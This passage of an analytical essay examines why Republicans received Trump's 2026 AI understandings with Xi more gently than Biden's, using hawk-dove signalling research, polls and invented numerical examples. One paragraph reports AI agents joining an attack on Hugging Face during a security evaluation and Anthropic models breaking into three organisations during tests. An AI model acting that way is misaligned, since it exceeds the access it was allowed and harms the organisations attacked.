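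On chips, though, Trump had conceded more than Biden did. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, and hawks in both parties objected, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in about six months, though approval doesn't prove that the chips were delivered. His committee also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had suggested changes to the department's planned conditions on the sales. The Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored a bill to give Congress more oversight of such exports, and the Senate included it in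 its defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

Michael McCaul, who had called Biden's Woodside summit "yet another fruitless meeting", criticised Trump's Nvidia chip sales to China on Fox News. "We are arming China by selling these chips," he said, according to *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), from the celebrity news site RadarOnline. In 2023 he had also objected to Biden's removal of a Chinese police institute from the Entity List, so he applied the same standard to concessions by presidents of both parties. RadarOnline reports no complaint from him about Trump meeting Xi, though the meeting itself had been the more prominent part of his criticism of Biden.

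Marco Rubio's position changed most, but it is the weakest evidence of what Republicans thought, because a cabinet member can hardly refuse to back the president. As a senator in 2024, he sponsored a bill to end China's normal trade status. On 20 November 2026, as secretary of state, he stood behind Trump while the president announced his guardrails with Xi.

Republicans could accept the talks without softening their language about China. In June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit, Mast described America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain" of the AI contest in an article that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Two days earlier, Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead.

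### Reporters and specialists

AI got much more prominent coverage after the September summit than after Woodside, when CBS News and most other outlets led with fentanyl or military contacts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) led with AI and put trade and military talks second.

Coverage of Shenzhen was less favorable. NPR's report, published by the Arizona station KJZZ as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found that the trip had produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. McCaul's staff had made the same complaint about Woodside in 2023, calling its result "a mere promise of more meetings". NPR did treat the AI guardrails as a significant change, because Trump had insisted that regulation would help China win the race, but noted that nobody had explained what they would contain or when the two sides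 would negotiate them. NPR's headline on Lima two years earlier was warmer, which could reflect a preference for Biden, but Lima had also produced a sentence that both governments published.

Conservative news reports passed on Bessent's account with little scepticism. The Epoch Times was founded by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing persecutes, and is fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, yet Frudd's report there quoted no critic of the understanding. Frudd quoted Trump's claim that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and asked the White House for more about the agreement but got no answer. In 2023 The Washington Times, another conservative newspaper, had reported warnings that China would not keep any AI deal with Biden. This comparison rests on two news stories from different papers, and opinion columnists may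 have been harsher in either year.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated the summits' modest results as normal diplomacy, whereas Gallagher and McCaul had treated a meeting without results as a humiliation. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), Heritage found "few major new deals" in Beijing and said that future meetings would be about managing tensions and "testing commitments" rather than resolving the main disputes. The Heritage Foundation (2026) called the upcoming Washington summit a "maintenance check" and again expected few major announcements. It wanted Trump to avoid strategic concessions, which was also a Republican demand in 2023.

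Specialists had doubts about the substance. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views on the summit from Stanford's DigiChina project, summed up the promise of the new channels as "uncertain". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the Shenzhen principle in an interview with VOA. He said that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thought that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expected fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and he wanted researchers to study in detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

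Liao worries about the officer in the last row of the table, who approves whatever the software proposes. John Shanahan had made the same criticism of the Lima statement. Extending the principle from nuclear weapons to all major military actions makes the problem larger, because conventional commanders make far more decisions and use far more software.

George Chen, a partner at the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI. He said a farm deal could also help Trump politically after Republican losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Farmers can see whether China is buying their crops, much as Moolenaar could connect Biden's fentanyl agreement to deaths in Michigan. No group of voters has a comparable stake in an AI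 dialogue.

### Party, and what else had changed

Moolenaar's answer to Brennan and the patience at Heritage both suggest that Republicans judge a meeting with Xi partly by which president attends it. This explanation has limits, because Republicans had hardly attacked Biden's AI understandings. In 2023 they condemned the whole Woodside summit without mentioning the AI talks, and the Select Committee ignored the Lima statement. So the change under Trump was in how they treated the meetings, since they had shown little hostility to AI talks before. Loyalty also did not stop McCaul, Mast and Banks from challenging the administration's chip policy.

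By the autumn of 2026, it had also become harder to dismiss American worries about runaway AI as academic, as the Chinese delegates had done in Geneva. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. The Anadolu Agency reported that models made by Anthropic had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Bessent told CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was a "step function" improvement and that others would follow. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their systems, which gave him a practical reason to want a warning channel with Beijing.

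AI executives were also asking for restraint. The news agency ANI reported that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, reposted his essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". She was criticising lawmakers for doing too little about AI, not objecting to talks with China.

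In these conditions, any president could have defended AI talks more easily than Biden could in 2023, so some of the gentler reception probably had nothing to do with Trump. But higher stakes could also have made Republicans more suspicious of an understanding with the main competitor, and Trump and Bessent took care to reassure them. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In Shenzhen, Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that "we have to be careful".

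Advances in AI don't explain Moolenaar's change of tone, because he was talking about nuclear weapons. The New START treaty may partly explain it, since its expiry in February 2026 left the United States and Russia without limits on their largest weapons. But China was already expanding its arsenal in 2024, so Moolenaar could have made the case for discussing nuclear risk with Xi then, and he made it only when the president was a Republican.

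## Who gains credit at home for small agreements with a rival?

Republicans were more patient with Trump's meetings with Xi than they had been with Biden's, so Americans may judge an agreement partly by the president who makes it. A poll would be the simplest way to check, but nobody seems to have published one about the Woodside agreement, the Geneva meeting or the Lima statement.

*Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution about AI, reports a poll of 1,222 adults taken on 13 December 2023, four weeks after the Woodside summit. The poll covered regulation and the danger of somebody using AI to make biological weapons, not the Biden–Xi talks. The Economist/YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,500 adults from 18 to 20 November and found that 13% had a favourable opinion of Xi, 57% an unfavourable one and 31% no opinion.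 Any president who made a joint promise with Xi was therefore making it with a leader most Americans disliked.

Two polls from before the summit give a rough idea of public opinion on such agreements. In late July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 60% of voters wanted international regulation of military AI, similar to that for nuclear weapons. In September, a poll for Foreign Policy for America (2023), a group that later praised Biden for meeting Xi, found that 73% of respondents thought the United States should hold high-level talks with China. Advocacy groups commissioned both polls, and the first result doesn't concern China in particular or anything the United States would have to give up. At most, the polls suggest that Biden was doing something a majority already wanted. Voters can agree with a president on an issue without thinking better of him, or without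 hearing what he did about it.

### Why a hawk's concession persuades

Richard Nixon had a long record of opposing communism when he visited Beijing in 1972, and "only Nixon could go to China" has since become a saying. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) uses "hawk" for someone who favours coercion or confrontation in foreign policy and "dove" for someone who favours cooperation and compromise. Two papers from 1998 explain why voters may trust a hawk's agreement more than a dove's, even though doves want peace more.

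Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about values. People who disagree about facts could settle on a policy if they knew what the president knows, but more information won't settle a dispute about values. Only the president knows which kind of dispute he faces, so when a left-wing president proposes a left-wing policy, voters can't tell whether the facts require it or he just likes it. A right-wing president who proposes the same policy is acting against his own preferences, so voters can infer that the facts require it.

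In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) assume that voters are also unsure of the president's ideology. He can't simply tell them what he knows, because they would wonder whether his preferences had influenced what he said. Under some conditions, a governing party's chances of re-election then rise as its policy becomes more out of character. This goes further than the saying, because a hawk might gain votes by making peace, not just avoid losing them.

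As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 possible agreements with China would be good for the United States and 100 would be bad, and voters can't tell which is which. A hawk would sign 80 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. A dove would sign 90 of the good ones, but also 70 of the bad ones, because he likes agreements. If voters see the hawk sign an agreement, their confidence that it is good rises from 50% to 89%, because 80 of the 90 he would sign are good. If they see the dove sign one, their confidence rises only to 56%, because 90 of the 160 he would sign are good.

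The dove in this example is honest and competent, and he signs more of the good agreements than the hawk, who misses 20 that would have helped the country. Goldfien argues that the dove's advantage is his greater willingness to negotiate in the first place. He thinks this eagerness matters most where leaders don't face elections, as with Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, while the hawk's credibility matters most in democracies. The AI talks fit this trade-off in one respect, because Biden's officials wanted the dialogue enough to start it, while Trump's, who might have found it easier to defend, showed little interest for more than a year.

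### An experiment with an imaginary president

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether a hawk has this advantage. For the main one, which they described in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), YouGov recruited 1,200 American adults in April and May 2017 to read about an imaginary president in 2027. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he was withdrawing American troops from a dispute with China in the Arctic and cancelling military exercises there, and the other half read that he was keeping the existing policy.

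Respondents disliked the withdrawal whether a hawk or a dove ordered it. It raised disapproval by about 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, giving the hawk an advantage of more than 23 points. At this stage, the hawk was still worse off than if he had done nothing.

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China had taken advantage of the withdrawal, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove much more than the hawk. If China had responded with friendship, they still penalised the dove but rewarded the hawk, the only case in which making peace raised a president's approval.

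The researchers found two reasons for the difference. Respondents were more confident that peace served the national interest when a hawk pursued it, which fits the 1998 papers. They were also more likely to see the hawk as a moderate, whereas a dove who withdraws troops may look like an extremist. A follow-up study of 1,455 people in November 2019 found that respondents generally disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they didn't trust his country to keep its side of the agreement.

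A real president's party and reputation usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one the public is reacting to. In the experiment, a Republican dove was as likely as a Republican hawk, so party loyalty alone can't explain a difference between hawks and doves.

### What a dove has to pay

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), ask what a dove would have to give up to make the same agreement. They suggest that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could also have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive". They use a mathematical model and four historical cases instead of a survey, so they report no effect size to compare with the Arctic experiment's.

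Their model describes how satisfied a politician is with a given level of military spending:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

Here m is the share of resources his country spends on its forces, and n is the share its rival spends. The first part is what remains to spend at home. The second is the country's share of influence abroad, multiplied by g, which measures how much he cares about that influence and is high for a hawk.

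Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States spends 20% and its rival 10%, and that a treaty would cut the rival's spending to 5%. A hawk with a g of 0.9 is content with 20% if the rival cheats and would choose about 16% if it complies, so he has a reason to cut only if he trusts the treaty. A dove with a g of 0.5 would choose about 12% if the rival cheats and 11% if it complies. He wants a large cut in either case, so senators can't tell from the dove's signature whether the rival is trustworthy.

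A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject and whose opinion others follow. The senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement can persuade others even when everyone knows about the trade, because the senator would demand much more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. In the earlier example, suppose the senator endorses 80% of the good agreements the dove signs and 10% of the bad ones. The endorsed agreements would include 72 good ones and 7 bad ones, so an endorsement would raise confidence in the dove's agreement from 56% to 91%, slightly above confidence in the hawk's.

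The historical cases are two pairs of nuclear treaties, each with one signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat. In 1972 the Senate approved Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2. He had promised the military a new submarine and bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said they were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter's arms treaty needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator known for toughness on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3% and had moved to about 4% by December 1979. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty.

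The two treaties in the second pair had more similar terms. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia by 95 votes to none. Barack Obama's New START set similar limits, but it passed by only 71 to 26 in December 2010, after he had promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had courted most, still refused to support it, and Obama had to find another endorser. The comparison isn't perfect, because Russia invaded Georgia between the two treaties, giving senators new grounds for distrust. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that opponents also complained about Obama's wish to abolish nuclear weapons.

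Biden needed no votes for his agreements with Xi, so he didn't have to make concessions to win endorsements. But this also meant that no hawk in Congress had a reason to vouch for the agreements. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to avoid ratification more often as deeper party divisions increase the concessions needed to get a treaty approved. Biden's choice of political commitments fits their prediction, but it's weak support because no president would ask the Senate to ratify a promise to hold talks.

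### Do Biden and Trump fit the labels?

More Americans saw Biden as a dove than as a hawk, and the reverse was true of Trump. YouGov's *Foreign Policy Hawks and Doves* (2023) reports a survey of 1,000 adults taken between 5 and 11 December, three weeks after the Woodside summit. Asked whether each recent president "was more of a foreign policy hawk or a dove", 19% called Biden a hawk, 45% called him a dove and 36% weren't sure. For Trump the figures were 55%, 13% and 32%. Among Republicans, 60% called Biden a dove, as did 42% of Democrats.

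The labels are rough, because YouGov didn't define them in its question and half of the respondents couldn't say which one fit themselves. Reputations also change. In 2014, 63% of Americans called George W. Bush a hawk, but by 2023 only 51% did. The survey predates Trump's decision to allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China and his three meetings with Xi in 2026, so his reputation as a hawk may have weakened since.

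The research could still explain why Republicans found it easier to accept Trump's meetings with Xi. On this account, John Moolenaar was patient because he trusted a hawk to know when talking was worthwhile, but party loyalty would explain his patience equally well. Kreps and colleagues show that their model can't distinguish the two motives, because a senator who wants to deny the other party a victory votes exactly as a slightly more hawkish senator would. Democratic voters' views might help to separate them. If Trump's reputation as a hawk makes his agreements more persuasive, these voters should also trust a deal with China more because he made it, whereas they should trust it less if only party matters. Pollsters don't seem to have asked them about this.

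Goldfien adds that doves have a political reason to act tougher than they would like, so that opponents can't call them soft. Biden's officials did something similar before Geneva, when they announced what they would refuse to discuss. Before Lima, Biden himself was largely free of this pressure because he would never face the voters again, although his party would. Goldfien argues that leaders who don't answer to voters are freer to act on dovish preferences. But he is writing about autocrats, and Biden's negotiators had started work on the Lima sentence long before the election.

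### From troops and treaties to one sentence

These studies deal with bigger decisions than Biden's. Withdrawing troops from the Arctic would change what American forces do, and an arms treaty would limit the weapons the country may have. The Lima statement changed no American policy. Cukierman and Tommasi try to explain "substantial policy changes", and an agreement that repeats existing policy is not out of character for either a hawk or a dove. The table returns to the invented example and changes one assumption at a time.

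| Invented assumptions | Voters' confidence after a hawk signs | Voters' confidence after a dove signs |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 89% | 56% |
| Voters are already 95% sure the agreement is good | 99% | 96% |
| Both presidents would sign 90% of good agreements and 90% of bad ones | 50% | 50% |
| The hawk has become fond of deals and would sign 50% of the bad ones | 62% | 56% |

The Lima statement resembles the case in the second row, because almost everyone who commented agreed that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When voters already approve of an agreement, a dove loses little by signing it and a hawk gains little. The theory therefore predicts a quiet reception for either kind of president, and Biden got roughly that from Congress.

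The third row describes agreements that have so little downside for a president that he would sign them whether or not they did any good. It also applies if the president can't tell which agreements are good. The 1998 papers assume that he knows more than the voters, as Nixon presumably did about China. But promises about AI are so hard to verify that an American president may know little more than a newspaper reader about whether Beijing will keep its word. His signature then shows what he hopes for but is weak evidence of China's intentions.

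The Woodside summit as a whole was closer to the original example. Voters had reasons to doubt that a meeting with Xi would serve American interests, and Biden removed a Chinese police institute from a trade blacklist in return for help with fentanyl. Republicans attacked the meeting, as the Arctic experiment would suggest. On the strictest reading, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would also belong with the original example, because many people would doubt a promise that limited American weapons, and a hawk's name on it would help. On the loosest reading, it belongs in the third row.

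The research therefore explains the reception of the summits better than the reception of the sentences on AI. It also does little to explain why the AI agreements drew so little credit and so little opposition.

### Did anyone notice?

The simplest explanation is that most people never heard of the agreements. If so, these agreements should have had no effect on Biden's popularity, and better-publicized ones should have drawn stronger reactions.

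The public very plausibly paid little attention to the Lima statement. According to Kreps and colleagues, a Pew survey in December 2010, just before the vote on New START, found that 52% of Americans had heard a little about the treaty and 31% nothing at all, though a majority supported it. Senators had argued over that treaty for months, so the share who heard little or nothing about one sentence from Lima is unlikely to be below 83%. Respondents in the Arctic experiment all read about the withdrawal before giving an opinion, so its results probably overstate what a real president would lose over a concession most voters missed.

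But politicians don't stay quiet just because voters aren't paying attention. Senators fought hard over New START although the public barely noticed it. The Lima statement got better headlines than the AI talks agreed at Woodside but seems to have drawn no more reaction from the Select Committee's Republicans, so something other than a lack of publicity must explain their silence.

### One verdict for the whole summit

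Politicians may have praised or condemned each summit as a whole. If so, their reactions should depend on what they thought of meeting Xi, and would have been much the same without AI on the agenda.

The Republican statements about Woodside are consistent with this, since they hardly mention AI. The presidential campaign made Republicans unlikely to respond more selectively. Two days before the summit, Michigan Public reported that Nikki Haley had pledged to cut off trade with China over fentanyl and had suggested that Ron DeSantis was soft because he wouldn't promise the same. One person quoted in the report said of the candidates, "They're all trying to out-hawk each other." None of them could have gained much in such a race by praising one harmless part of Biden's summit.

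This explanation works less well for the other two steps. The Geneva meeting took place six months after one summit and six months before the next, so critics could have judged it separately, but few seem to have done so. The Lima statement came out of a summit, but the Select Committee's Republicans don't seem to have condemned that summit afterwards as they had condemned Woodside.

To test whether the AI talks earned Biden credit at home, a survey could describe the Woodside summit to two groups and mention the talks to only one. If both groups gave Biden the same rating, that would suggest the talks made no difference to how the public saw him. Nobody appears to have run such a survey.

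### No cost, no vote

The AI agreements also required nothing from anyone in Congress, not even a vote. If this explanation is right, members will stay quiet about an agreement that requires no sacrifice and object to one that does, whichever president makes it.

This explanation fits more of the evidence than the others do. Michael McCaul objected to Biden's concession over the blacklist and Trump's over chips, but he doesn't seem to have objected to either president's AI talks. A theory based only on party would not have predicted that. Obama's experience also supports this explanation, since New START needed 67 votes and the senators who controlled them could demand $85 billion.

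The absence of a political fight also helps to explain the lack of credit. A president gains a reputation for skill or courage by getting something difficult through, and the Lima statement faced no such difficulty at home. Nunn and Bob Corker, the senator who finally endorsed New START, had a stake in the treaties they had bargained over. Nobody in Congress had bargained over the Lima statement, so no senator could claim part of the credit.

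Mike Gallagher's objection to negotiating with Xi applies equally to agreements in which the United States gives up nothing, so concessions can't be the whole explanation for the attacks on Biden's diplomacy.

### Waiting for a result

The leaders promised talks at Woodside, and the Geneva talks led to no announcement. People may see talking as something governments ought to do anyway, and give credit only when a rival changes its conduct. The 73% who wanted high-level talks with China might then not credit a president for holding them. If this explanation is right, a substantive statement should be received better than a promise of meetings, and critics should complain about the lack of results.

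Only reporters and a few specialists received the Lima statement more warmly than the Geneva talks. In 2023, McCaul's staff dismissed the Woodside summit as a promise of more meetings, and when Moolenaar gave Biden some credit that year, it was for the fentanyl deal. But if substance were enough to win political credit, at least some Democrats in Congress should have promoted the Lima statement, and reports of the summit quote none who did.

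The second stage of the Arctic experiment suggests why. Respondents changed their opinion of the president once they learned what China had done, and only a hawkish president whose gesture China had returned ended up more popular. Americans can't see whether Beijing is keeping the Lima promise, so they never get the information that might lead them to reward or punish Biden for trusting Xi.

The channel for AI incidents that Trump's officials agreed with China in September 2026 differs in this respect. If Beijing used it to warn Washington about a runaway system, or failed to use it when one escaped, the public might well hear about it.
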